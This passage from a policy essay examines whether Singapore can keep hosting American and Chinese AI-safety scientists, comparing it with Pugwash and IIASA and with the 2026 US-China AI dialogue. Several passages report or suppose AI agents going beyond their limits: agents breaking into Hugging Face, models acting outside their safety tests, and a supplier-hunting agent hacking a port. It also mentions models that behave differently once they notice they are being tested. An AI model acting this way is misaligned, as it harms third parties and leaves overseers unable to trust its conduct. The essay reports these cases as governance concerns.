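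In March 1987 the White House vetoed a proposal for US$500,000. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows, who had worked with the institute, attacked the decision in a newspaper column (Meadows 1987). She called the spying charge laughable, since the institute's computers were antiquated and its experts worked on subjects such as water pollution. She was defending a project she valued, and McDonald reports that people still disagreed in the 1990s about what the classified record showed.

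In 1989 the American Academy told Washington that it would leave IIASA unless the government restored the dues. The Berlin Wall fell that November, and officials concluded the same month that no security objection remained. George H. W. Bush also wanted research on climate change, which IIASA could supply. The government resumed full funding in 1992, and the National Academies took back the membership in 2003, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*. The institute still operates, and its *United States of America* page carries research news from October 2026.

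The institute survived the American government's departure because it had enough members that no single power had to fund it alone. Its supporters in Congress, universities and companies also had their own reasons to defend it, and the Soviet member was patient. Its subjects carried little military risk, although the administration still objected on security grounds.

### Singapore beside the earlier hosts

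The four cases differ from one another almost as much as they do from Singapore's International Scientific Exchange (ISE).

| Case | Host's legal status | Who attended | Could instruments check the subject? | Who held the knowledge? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash | Varied, from NATO members to neutral Austria | Scientists as individuals, some under government control | Partly | Mostly governments | Yearly meetings, with a permanent committee |
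| Geneva, 1958 | Permanently neutral | Official experts | Yes, except for small underground tests | Governments | One meeting, followed by negotiations |
| Helsinki and Vienna, 1969–72 | Finland tied to Moscow by treaty; Austria permanently neutral | Officials | Yes, by satellite | Governments | Seven sessions |
| IIASA | Permanently neutral | Researchers on fixed-term contracts | Not needed, as the work was open | Universities and academies | Standing institute |
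| Singapore's ISE | Not legally neutral | Company staff, academics and some officials, as individuals | Mostly not yet | Largely private companies | Two meetings, with agency staff working between them |

A host's legal neutrality mattered less than the word "neutral" suggests. Finland hosted the missile talks although its 1948 treaty with Moscow committed it to resist an attack on the Soviet Union through Finnish territory. Singapore has a comparable tie to the United States, which has access to its bases, so that tie need not disqualify it. But the missile talks alternated between two cities, one preferred by each power. Singapore has been the only host of both exchanges, so a Chinese delegation that became uneasy there would have no second venue within the same series.

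The ISE most resembles Pugwash in who attends. No participant in Singapore could commit the United States or China. Pugwash scientists made up for the same limitation through access to their governments, but Singapore's contributors are not equally well placed to do so. Two came in 2026 from a research institute under a Chinese ministry, while no American federal body sent anyone in either year. Evangelista has asked, without answering, whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access that some Soviet scientists had. He also notes that Chinese and American experts have far more private contact than Soviet and American experts did, so any single meeting is less special.

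Verification is the largest difference. A seismograph in Norway could record a Soviet explosion without Moscow's permission, but no instrument can detect from abroad whether a laboratory has trained a dangerous model or left out a safety test. Methods for checking the use of computing power are at an early stage. Existing tests also give unstable results, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes found when they scored the same model differently. Seismology was a much older science than AI evaluation, yet its experts at the 1958 conference still agreed on a figure too early. If Singapore's scientists ever propose a threshold for dangerous abilities, they should expect new data to move it and say in advance how they would revise it.

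Private firms had a small part in the Cold War talks. Governments owned the weapons and classified the knowledge, so they could settle matters by signing an agreement. With AI, the people who know most about frontier models work for companies, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would depend on those companies' cooperation. This gives talks in Singapore an advantage over purely official ones, since they can include engineers from Alibaba and Anthropic. But a company can also undo the arrangement by keeping its staff at home, even if no government withdraws.

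Singapore differs from IIASA most clearly in permanence. The ISE has no charter, member organisations or dues, so an American administration that disliked it could not cancel a membership, as happened with IIASA. But IIASA's members had obligations and a stake in its survival, and some of them fought for it. Singapore's government organises the ISE, and nobody else has a duty to continue it if Singapore loses interest. A few foreign academies or foundations paying a modest share of the costs would spread that responsibility, though Singapore would need to choose them more carefully than Pugwash chose Eaton.

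### Singapore's own summits

Singapore has hosted adversaries for decades. In April 1993 representatives of China and Taiwan met there for their first high-level talks. Neither government recognised the other, so each sent the head of a nominally private foundation, and the two men signed four agreements on practical matters such as registered mail and document checks. As at IIASA, working through non-governmental bodies let the two sides cooperate while their governments avoided a question of recognition.

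Presidents Xi Jinping and Ma Ying-jeou met in Singapore on 7 November 2015, the first meeting between leaders of the two sides of the Taiwan Strait since 1949. They addressed each other as "Mr", split the dinner bill and signed no agreements. Singapore's main contribution was a venue where neither man appeared to be visiting the other's capital.

Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Singapore in June 2018. Singapore had suspended trade with North Korea seven months earlier to comply with UN sanctions, yet Kim still came. He evidently needed only a host that would keep him safe and treat him correctly, even if it had taken a position on his country. The two leaders signed a short statement in which Kim committed to work toward the complete denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula. The statement had no timetable or method of verification, and their next summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended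 without a deal.

The Shangri-La Dialogue is a better comparison with the ISE because it recurs. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, has held this security conference in Singapore since 2002 with the host government's support, and defence ministers, officers and scholars attend. American and Chinese defence chiefs often use it to meet privately, but either side can decline. In 2023 China's minister, Li Shangfu, shook hands with his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, but refused a formal meeting, partly because Li was under American sanctions. Austin met Li's successor there a year later. In 2025 China did not send its defence minister.

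This record is good evidence that Singapore can provide security and discretion, and that governments hostile to each other will accept its invitations. It is much weaker evidence about scientific talks. Summit guests bring their own agendas and drafts, while at the ISE Singapore's officials help choose the guests and supply some of the writers, which gives a suspicious delegation more to object to. Being seen to meet can also be enough for leaders, but scientists need weeks of work on definitions and data, as in Geneva in 1958. The five hours of discussion scheduled in April 2025 were closer to the length of a summit.

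## Whether the role survives American withdrawal and direct talks with Beijing

Rival leaders have come to Singapore partly because they could not easily visit each other. But Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Their officials have also begun to discuss AI directly, which could make a neutral host unnecessary. The American government has stepped back from most international work on AI safety since early 2025, so Singapore could also lose its American participants.

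### Washington steps back

The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office. JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained of censorship and regulation in the guise of national security. The centre still tests models, but it must now also guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing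 the UN's scientific panel.

The American government also declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report, on which the Singapore Consensus builds. The usual comparison, a fall from 33 backers to 29, exaggerates the loss because the 33 backers of the first edition included the UN, the OECD and the EU, while the 29 are all countries. The number of countries fell only from 30 to 29. China remained a backer, but the country lost was the one whose companies make most of the strongest models.

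Trump's main reason for all this is the race with China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports his insistence that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China take the lead. He also objects to foreigners making the rules. In Shenzhen he declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also thinks Washington can manage the dangers by itself. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) cites a post in which he presented his leadership and regulatory authority as sufficient protection. It adds that his administration has set up a nominally voluntary review of new models before release.

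The retreat is selective. The United States still belongs to the network of testing institutes, signed the New Delhi Declaration and leads Pax Silica. It also remains active in the G20, though *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said that Washington had hollowed out the Miami agenda. Trump seems to dislike forums where many countries could set rules for American companies. That objection doesn't apply to the ISE, which sets no rules, but Washington has sent nobody to it and does not appear to value the exchange much.

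### Washington and Beijing talk directly

Official talks on AI began before Trump's return. Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold them when they met in California in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. No second round followed before Biden left office.

Trump and Xi discussed a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, the month of the second ISE, but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterward that the dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry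 described the New York session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

On 26 September, after the Washington summit, both governments announced the incident channel and more talks in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry still called the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue".

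The two governments seem to want different things from the talks. Washington treats them as an arrangement between two powers. Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said on 28 September that China was ready to continue them but wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that the two countries "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump has rejected such rules.

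Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November Xi told Trump they should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, the state-run Global Times (2026) reported. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", without giving details.

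Bessent went further in a television interview that day, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This claim warrants caution because VOA found that no written statement from the meeting includes it. The Chinese foreign ministry's account also mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out.

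Bessent also described two rules in the same interview. One would involve humans in "any military decisions", and the other would stop AI from acting on its own only in "major military actions". Under the broad rule, an officer might have to approve every target that a drone selects. Under the narrow one, a general could approve an operation once and leave the rest to machines. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

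In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A year later, the Trump administration voted against Mexico's UN resolution on the same subject. If Bessent's account is right, Trump has now accepted from Xi a broader version of what his government rejected at the UN, so he may have objected more to the UN's involvement than to the principle.

There was little news about AI in early December. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said on 1 December that Washington sought "strategic stability" with China, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A memorandum on preventing military accidents, which Beijing had revealed after the September summit, was moving slowly because American officials disagreed about it. Neither government appears to have published an account of a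 separate November session on AI.

### The case that Singapore is redundant

Someone who thinks that Singapore's moment has passed could argue like this:

1. American and Chinese researchers needed a third country as host because their governments were not talking about AI.
2. The governments are now talking, and their leaders meet several times a year.
3. The official dialogue covers the subjects that matter, including how to test models before release.
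4. Officials can commit their governments, while scientists who attend as individuals cannot.
5. Experts have limited time and will spend it where governments make decisions.

If all five premises hold, the ISE becomes one more academic conference. The first premise misdescribes it, though. It never linked the two governments, and scientists from both countries could already meet elsewhere. Singapore offered a wide mix of engineers, testers and academics a way to work out a common text. The two forums therefore differ in most respects:

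| | Official AI dialogue | Singapore's exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads it | The US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier | IMDA and a committee of scientists |
| Who takes part | Officials | Company staff, academics and some officials, as individuals |
| Military AI | Included, by the American account | Left out |
| Published results | Short statements | Two research agendas and a report on AI agents |
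| Can it commit a government? | Yes | No |

The second premise is true, but the talks have produced little so far. The third depends on what the talks turn to next. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested at a Brookings Institution event on 6 October that the two sides hold technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control and how to test systems that behave differently once they notice the test. The 2026 Singapore Consensus covers both subjects. If government specialists took them up together, they would be doing some of the same work with more authority.

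The redundancy argument's best point is that governments can make companies use known safeguards, while the scientists in Singapore can only recommend them. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher who spoke at the same event, stressed the importance of a "green light from the top" from China's leaders.

The last premise is doubtful because the two forums draw on different people. Bessent and He would not have attended a two-day technical meeting on Sentosa about scoring benchmarks. The overlap is larger among the Chinese specialists who helped draft the Singapore Consensus, whom Beijing could easily want for its own delegation.

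### What officials can't easily do alone

The incident channel needs technical preparation before anyone can use it. Suppose an American retailer tells its AI agent to find cheaper suppliers, and the agent starts breaking into the computers of a Chinese port. The port's engineers see an attack from American IP addresses, and Beijing uses the channel to ask whether Washington is behind it. The American official who answers needs to know which company runs the agent, whether a person ordered the attack and whether anyone has stopped the agent. The official probably knows none of this and may not know whom to call.

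The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised a similar case after OpenAI's agents hacked several websites. According to The Straits Times, he saw no clear way for either government to assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. Chan would start with limited sharing, including discussion of incidents already public, and expand it gradually. None of these measures requires a treaty, though someone has to write the definitions.

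The technical work does not have to be done in Singapore. The American testing centre and China's CAICT both have specialists, and in 1958 governments sent experts of their own choosing to Geneva. Singapore's advantage is that it has already done part of the work with people from both countries, including principles for tracing what an agent did and for whom. It has no such advantage on military AI, which the Singapore Consensus leaves out. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war are still lacking, and called developing them "homework" to do before a disaster.

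Companies are mostly missing from the official negotiations, even when their executives attend the summits. The Straits Times reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang was present at the Beijing and Washington summits, and the German Marshall Fund expected Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk at the state dinner for Xi. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, doubted that the talks would do much to slow competition, because companies on both sides would keep seeking an advantage.

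A swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI said it did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Until then, a government hotline could have passed on nothing useful about the cause. According to the German Marshall Fund, Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, have also acted outside the limits of their safety tests. Engineers at Google and Moonshot would learn more from comparing how their test environments failed than from a summary prepared by a treasury.

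Official channels can also stop suddenly. The United States and China agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on avoiding accidents between their ships and aircraft. China suspended the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. In July 2024 Beijing broke off nuclear arms-control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Channels can also fail without a formal suspension, as in 1999, when American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

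The AI dialogue is vulnerable to trade disputes because it grew out of the trade consultations. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule. Good relations also depend heavily on the two presidents. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but Trump has only two years left in office. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Three meetings in a year are a start, but the habit may not last once either president leaves office.

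On the other hand, the talks have continued despite the chip rule. Trump and Xi met three days after it came out and promised more cooperation on AI. American and Chinese naval officers met in Shanghai that same week.

Scientists have kept talking through at least one break in official talks. The International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Beijing in March 2024, while the maritime talks were still suspended. This supports keeping an unofficial forum, but it supports those dialogues as much as it supports Singapore.

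### Who has to keep coming

The ISE has so far continued without American federal officials. Company staff and academics from the United States attended in May 2026, fifteen months after Washington rejected the Paris statement, and Chinese companies took part for the first time. Private participants evidently did not need American officials to be there, although fewer people came from the leading American developers than in 2025.

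This evidence has two weaknesses. The second meeting took place before the distillation accusation of September and the chip rule of November. Also, Washington had only ignored the exchange, and open disapproval is harder on a company. When the Reagan administration turned against IIASA in 1982, private supporters maintained the American membership, but soon with about half the money.

The leading American laboratories are the participants Singapore most needs to keep. Without OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, few participants would have trained a frontier model, and Chinese engineers would have less reason to come. The federal government could discourage the laboratories from attending without passing a law. It reviews their models before release, controls where advanced chips may go, and can create difficulties for companies that displease it. On 20 November Trump also announced penalties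 for companies that try to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ. A laboratory that wants a favour from Washington might decide that a workshop in Singapore isn't worth a dispute with the government.

Chinese companies matter almost as much, and their attendance depends more directly on politics. Official talks could help Singapore here, because a manager at Alibaba or Huawei runs less risk by sending an engineer to a meeting on AI risks if Xi has approved a dialogue on the same subject. The two forums may therefore support each other, although the redundancy argument treats them as competitors. Still, the absence of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek is a larger gap than the absence of any Chinese ministry, because these companies know best how their widely used models fail.

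American employers also have a new reason to prefer Singapore to a Chinese city. On 30 November three American government bodies issued an advisory warning that recent Chinese rules had made the country "a riskier place to do business", according to The Standard's *US warns recent Beijing rules make China 'riskier' for firms* (2026). They also warned that China might restrict some managers and employees from entering or leaving. China's commerce ministry replied that they were misrepresenting its business environment. Whoever is right, a company lawyer who reads the advisory will find it easier to approve a trip to Singapore than one to Shanghai.

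Scientists can produce a good text without either government attending. Officials matter afterward, when somebody has to turn a research finding into a testing requirement or an incident form. Because CAICT attends and no American counterpart does, the results can reach the Chinese government directly but the American government only through companies and former officials.

### Three courses to 2028

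The direct talks could take over Singapore's role. In that case the two governments would settle what counts as an incident, exchange testing methods through their own specialists, and bring in companies when they needed them. Singapore would keep its work on languages and commercial testing but lose the most senior safety researchers. Company engineers on the official delegations would be the sign of this shift. Continued meetings alone would be weak evidence, because officials can meet for years without doing technical work. The Straits Times quotes Chan as calling an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", so even successful talks would probably leave most research questions to others.

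Alternatively, Singapore could do technical work to support the talks. Officials might, for example, ask scientists there for a scale of incident severity and take it to the next round. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China for the United States, told the Brookings audience that standards and guidelines were more realistic than arms control, partly because the data for arms control are lacking. The ISE is well suited to work on standards and guidelines. The clearest sign that Singapore had taken on this role would be staff from the American testing centre and from CAICT on the same list of contributors, or a joint statement that cites a Singapore text.

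This would be the most useful role for Singapore and probably the hardest to get. Neither government's public account of the dialogue appears to mention Singapore, and Washington has just listed the country as a chip-smuggling risk. Once the researchers' conclusions fed into negotiations, both governments would also want a say in the guest list and the draft, and an engineer from Huawei or Anthropic might speak less freely.

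The talks could also collapse over Taiwan, the trade truce or the American election of November 2028, in which candidates may compete to sound tough on China. A sign of collapse would be both sides announcing a round, then letting it pass without setting a new date. Singapore would become one of the few places where the two countries' specialists still met, but the crisis that ended the talks might also keep them at home. The list of contributors to the next exchange would show which effect was stronger. If it included people from both Alibaba and OpenAI while their governments were not speaking, there would be much better evidence than there is now that Singapore's role is useful.

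## What small states can add, and the evidence so far

Singapore's role depends on what Washington and Beijing do, but also on whether a small state can change how larger ones behave. Two ideas from the study of diplomacy help answer that question.

### Groups and niches

In his 1969 review essay "Lilliputians' Dilemmas", the American political scientist Robert Keohane sorted states by how much their leaders think they can affect the international system. The strongest can shape it alone. Others have little effect alone but can have a significant one through a small group or an international organisation. The weakest have a say only in groups so large that each member has little influence, and a great power may dominate even those.

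Singapore has about six million people and no frontier model, so it cannot by itself change how companies build AI. It has one of 193 votes in the UN General Assembly. The ISE is closer to the small group that Keohane had in mind, and Singapore has unusual influence there as the organiser.

The other idea is niche diplomacy, in which a country concentrates on a field where it can lead instead of trying to cover everything. Norway, for instance, specialised in peace talks and hosted secret Israeli–Palestinian negotiations in 1993. Gareth Evans, an Australian foreign minister, coined the phrase, and the Canadian scholar Andrew Cooper used it as the title of a 1997 book on middle powers.

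Singapore's possible niches include hosting scientists and testing models in Asian languages. Its officials also describe a commercial one. In September 2026 Tan Kiat How said the country should become "exceptionally good" at turning AI capability into economic and social value, according to The Straits Times. He compared this to its rise as a financial centre, which happened because foreign firms could operate there with confidence. On this view, the safety meetings help build a reputation that attracts companies. The safety and commercial aims could conflict if the scientists reached a conclusion that embarrassed a company Singapore wanted to attract.

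### The case for meeting in a third country

Suppose that rivals do both gain from some kinds of safety research. The case for a small host then needs three further premises:

1. American and Chinese researchers find it costly to meet in each other's countries.
2. A third country can lower that cost.
3. What they agree on there travels back to laboratories and governments.

A Chinese-run project gives some evidence that Americans find a Chinese platform harder to join than Singapore's. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a November study by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, had dozens of expert contributors. Some came from Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax, none of which has contributed to a Singapore Consensus. Europeans from Cambridge, Southampton and the British Standards Institution also took part, but no American AI developer or university did, though the organisers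 may not have invited any. In Singapore in 2026, American organisations had more contributors than Chinese ones.

Attending is riskier for some guests than for others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that FAR.AI, an American AI safety non-profit, co-hosted a workshop with Concordia AI at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. A non-profit has less to fear from a trip to Shanghai than a company that sells to the American government.

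Singapore makes it easier for American and Chinese researchers to meet, if only because it admits both without a visa and has no frontier developer of its own to promote. Other places can do this too, and Concordia AI held a workshop on the same subject in Paris that year. The stronger argument for Singapore is that it pays staff to continue the work between meetings, though this matters only if the work has some effect afterward.

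### Four signs of an effect

Almost any AI safety project resembles something in the Singapore Consensus, because its writers gathered their priorities partly from other people's lists. A resemblance therefore proves little. Better evidence would be that:

- funders cite the Consensus in their calls for proposals
- lawmakers or standards bodies use it
- Americans and Chinese start a joint project because they met in Singapore
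- negotiators take up its wording in official talks

The second edition was an obvious place to report such results. In its summary, introduction and conclusion, Bengio and colleagues explain what has changed in AI since 2025 and hope that their work can "inform research funding", but they name no grant, rule or project that followed from the first edition. This is weak evidence of failure, because the first edition was only 14 months old and a formal standard usually takes years. But they had good reason to mention a success if they knew of one.

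### Research money

No funder appears to have publicly credited the Consensus for a call for proposals, although one could use the list without saying so.

The most instructive case is The Alignment Project, a fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute. It awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, with grants of up to £1 million. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The institute and all of these backers had someone on at least one of the Singapore lists, so the people who award the money know the agenda.

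The influence may well have run in the other direction, though. The first Consensus drew on the British institute's research priorities, so the fund would probably have supported much the same work even if nobody had met in Singapore. The fund's coalition includes Canadian and Australian public bodies but no Singaporean or Chinese one. If Singapore had joined with even a small contribution, it could have argued for the Consensus's priorities from inside the fund.

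Singapore also has its own research funding. AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance* describes a 2025 grant call that pairs technical researchers with social scientists and humanities scholars to study AI's effects on society and institutions. That subject overlaps only partly with the Consensus, which excludes policy research.

Teo has invited others to fund the Consensus's priorities. If she named any who do, along with the amounts and the projects, outsiders could check whether the money was new and whether any of it went to work nobody else was supporting.

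### Standards and laws

It is unclear whether any law or formal standard draws on the Consensus. The main report is poorly suited to that use because it consists largely of unsolved research questions, which regulators cannot make into requirements for companies. The ten principles for AI agents would be easier to turn into rules, but they came out only in July 2026. Singapore's own proposal for an international testing standard builds on AI Verify and related tools.

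There is more evidence in voluntary guidance. The International AI Safety Report, in which Bengio and colleagues review how developers manage risk, mentions the Consensus alongside China's AI Safety Governance Framework. But the report and the Consensus share writers, so the mention shows little about whether the Consensus has reached new readers.

Tse and colleagues' framework comes closer to showing uptake by a laboratory. Concordia AI wrote it with Z.ai, a leading Chinese open-weight model developer that had nobody on either Singapore list. The framework covers six stages, from identifying a risk to governing it, and adapts each to models that developers can no longer control after release.

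The main change is to safety margins. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight developers need to take extra precautions at a lower level of risk than companies that keep their weights private. Suppose developers score how much a model helps with cyber attacks on a scale of 0 to 100. A company with private weights can watch for misuse and close accounts, so it might take extra precautions only above 70, while an open-weight developer might need to take them above perhaps 50. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control for now because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse.

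The paper cites the Consensus, the International AI Safety Report and a preliminary report by the UN's scientific panel as evidence that the risks of open weights are urgent. Stephen Casper, an American scientist at Harvard and one of the three lead writers of the 2026 Consensus, gave feedback on the draft. So a Chinese laboratory that stayed away from the Singapore meeting has put its name to a paper that cites the Consensus.

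This is the best evidence of uptake so far, but Brian Tse sat on the committee in Singapore and Oskar Galeev was another of the lead writers, so they were citing their own work. Their framework also extends an earlier one by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, and they would probably have written it anyway. It would be stronger evidence if Z.ai delayed or changed a release because of the framework.

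OpenAI also drew attention to Singapore's safety work in an article about building safety standards. Teo called this encouraging, CNA reported, but OpenAI highlighted the country's safety institute and its testing, which companies may find easier to use than a research agenda.

### Joint projects

Apart from the Consensus, no joint American and Chinese research project can clearly be traced to either meeting. The Shanghai workshop is a candidate, since Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Tse of Concordia AI contributed to both editions. But FAR.AI had already helped organise the first International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023, so the two groups probably didn't need Singapore to introduce them.

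The same problem applies to the World Internet Conference study. Its leaders, Zeng Yi of Renmin University and a Beijing safety institute and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, both contributed to the first Consensus, but they had already written a paper together in 2020. People who accept invitations to such meetings tend to know each other already. IMDA could measure the meeting's effect fairly cheaply by asking participants a year later whom they had first met there and what they had done together since.

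In a more practical kind of cooperation, Mastercard and Visa are working with Singapore's central bank and Ant International, a payments company that grew out of China's Ant Group, on common ways to identify AI agents and decide whether to trust them. If an agent buys a plane ticket, for example, the payment network needs to know who authorised the purchase. The 2026 companion report recommends much the same thing, which it calls traceable identity.

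The central bank has nobody on either list of contributors, and the project seems to have begun separately. Still, the project suggests where Singapore has leverage. Payment companies need the central bank's approval to operate there, and they lose money if nobody trusts an agent's purchases. OpenAI and Alibaba don't need Singapore's permission to train a model, so they can ignore its research agenda without penalty.

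### Wording in official talks

Governments have mentioned the Consensus in official settings, but Singapore is the source each time. Delegates at a government roundtable called it an important document for future global conversations, according to MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable*. Teo presented it to a UN panel session on science in AI governance (*Closing remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*). Lawrence Wong told the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' online meeting on 28 October 2026 that governments should build on existing work, including the Consensus, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*.

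Wong's speech is still a modest example of the Consensus reaching policy. The Consensus identifies shared incident reporting as one of the few research directions that are important in every policy field, and Wong proposed a pilot scheme for it three months after publication. Singapore's government had read the Consensus, which its own agency helped to write. Neither the United States nor China had signed the call that led to the meeting.

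The talks between Washington and Beijing also matched what researchers had recommended. Bengio and colleagues wrote in July that it was in the interest of the leaders meeting that year to agree on sharing information, and in September Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel. The summer's AI break-ins are a simpler explanation for the agreement, since both governments could see without scientists' advice that such incidents could cause trouble.

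*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes the channel at that point as little more than an open line between Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff. Without such staff, the channel had little technical work for a research agenda to shape.

### Small states as users of AI

Yang's comparison with disease also suggests a role for countries that make no models. Two governments can manage a missile crisis because few states have missiles, but AI models spread through millions of users. By September, Chinese models handled most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. Problems may therefore appear first where neither Washington nor Beijing is watching.

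In October, Wong argued that governments and businesses using frontier models run into serious failures and near misses that existing rules may not require anyone to report, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. The World Internet Conference study found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

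Singapore already has a network it could use. In 1992 it founded the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the UN that now has 108 members, more than half of the UN's membership. Singapore added a digital pillar to the forum in 2022, through which members share experience, according to The Straits Times. In 2024 Singapore and Rwanda launched an AI playbook for small states, which collects members' experience of making AI policy so that a ministry with few specialists doesn't have to start from nothing.

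In New York in September 2026, Teo said that most countries cannot develop frontier models and do not need to, but should get help adapting AI to their own languages and needs, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *黄循财总理：AI须受人类掌控 新加坡支持加强前沿AI监管*.

So far this work has little connection to the safety meetings. The playbook is mainly about adopting and governing AI, and no Rwandan institution appears on either list of contributors. Wong's pilot could connect this work to the meetings. If a clinic in Kigali used an American AI agent to order medicines, and the agent started changing doses without asking, the clinic might tell only its supplier. With a shared form and a contact in each ministry, a hospital in Tallinn could check its own agent the same week, and researchers would learn about a failure that no laboratory had seen.

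Keohane's warning applies here, because each member of a group of 108 has little influence and few could investigate an incident without help. Half a dozen willing members would be enough for a trial. It would also give small states something to bring to the next exchange in Singapore, where they are now mostly absent.

### What other hosts offer

Other small and middle states are active in AI diplomacy, and some have assets that Singapore cannot match.

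| Country | What it has that Singapore lacks | What Singapore has that it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Permanent legal neutrality, the UN's European headquarters, and the next global AI summit, due in Geneva in 2027 | Visa-free entry for both Americans and Chinese; a seat in the network of testing institutes |
| Norway and Finland | Leaders who launched the call for control of frontier AI | A regular meeting that includes engineers from American and Chinese companies |
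| South Korea | Large AI developers and memory-chip makers; a general AI law, in force since January 2026 | No treaty alliance with either power |
| United Arab Emirates | Much more money and energy for computing | A research agenda drafted with scientists from both powers |

South Korea is the closest match in technical skill, since its safety institute designed half of the scenarios in the joint test of AI agents. Its alliance with Washington did not stop Trump and Xi from meeting in the Korean city of Busan in October 2025, and its own companies are probably a bigger obstacle. They compete with American and Chinese developers, who might hesitate to discuss their failures at a meeting organised by a rival's government.

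The Emirates' wealth has not made them more independent. The Abu Dhabi company G42 gave up its Chinese investments under American pressure before Microsoft put US$1.5 billion into it in 2024. Singapore also depends on American chips, but its safety meetings need very few.

Norway and Finland both belong to NATO, and they can rally governments behind a political demand without Chinese scientists present. They are more useful to Singapore as partners. Their leaders convened 22 countries and the European Commission in October, and Singapore brought a scheme that officials could try out.

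Switzerland is the strongest alternative as a host. Geneva has hosted American and Chinese officials for talks on AI, and the 2027 summit will bring ministers and company executives there. Geneva could also be the second venue that Singapore's exchange, the ISE, lacks. Meetings could alternate between the two cities, as the missile talks did between Helsinki and Vienna, with the same writers working on the text throughout.
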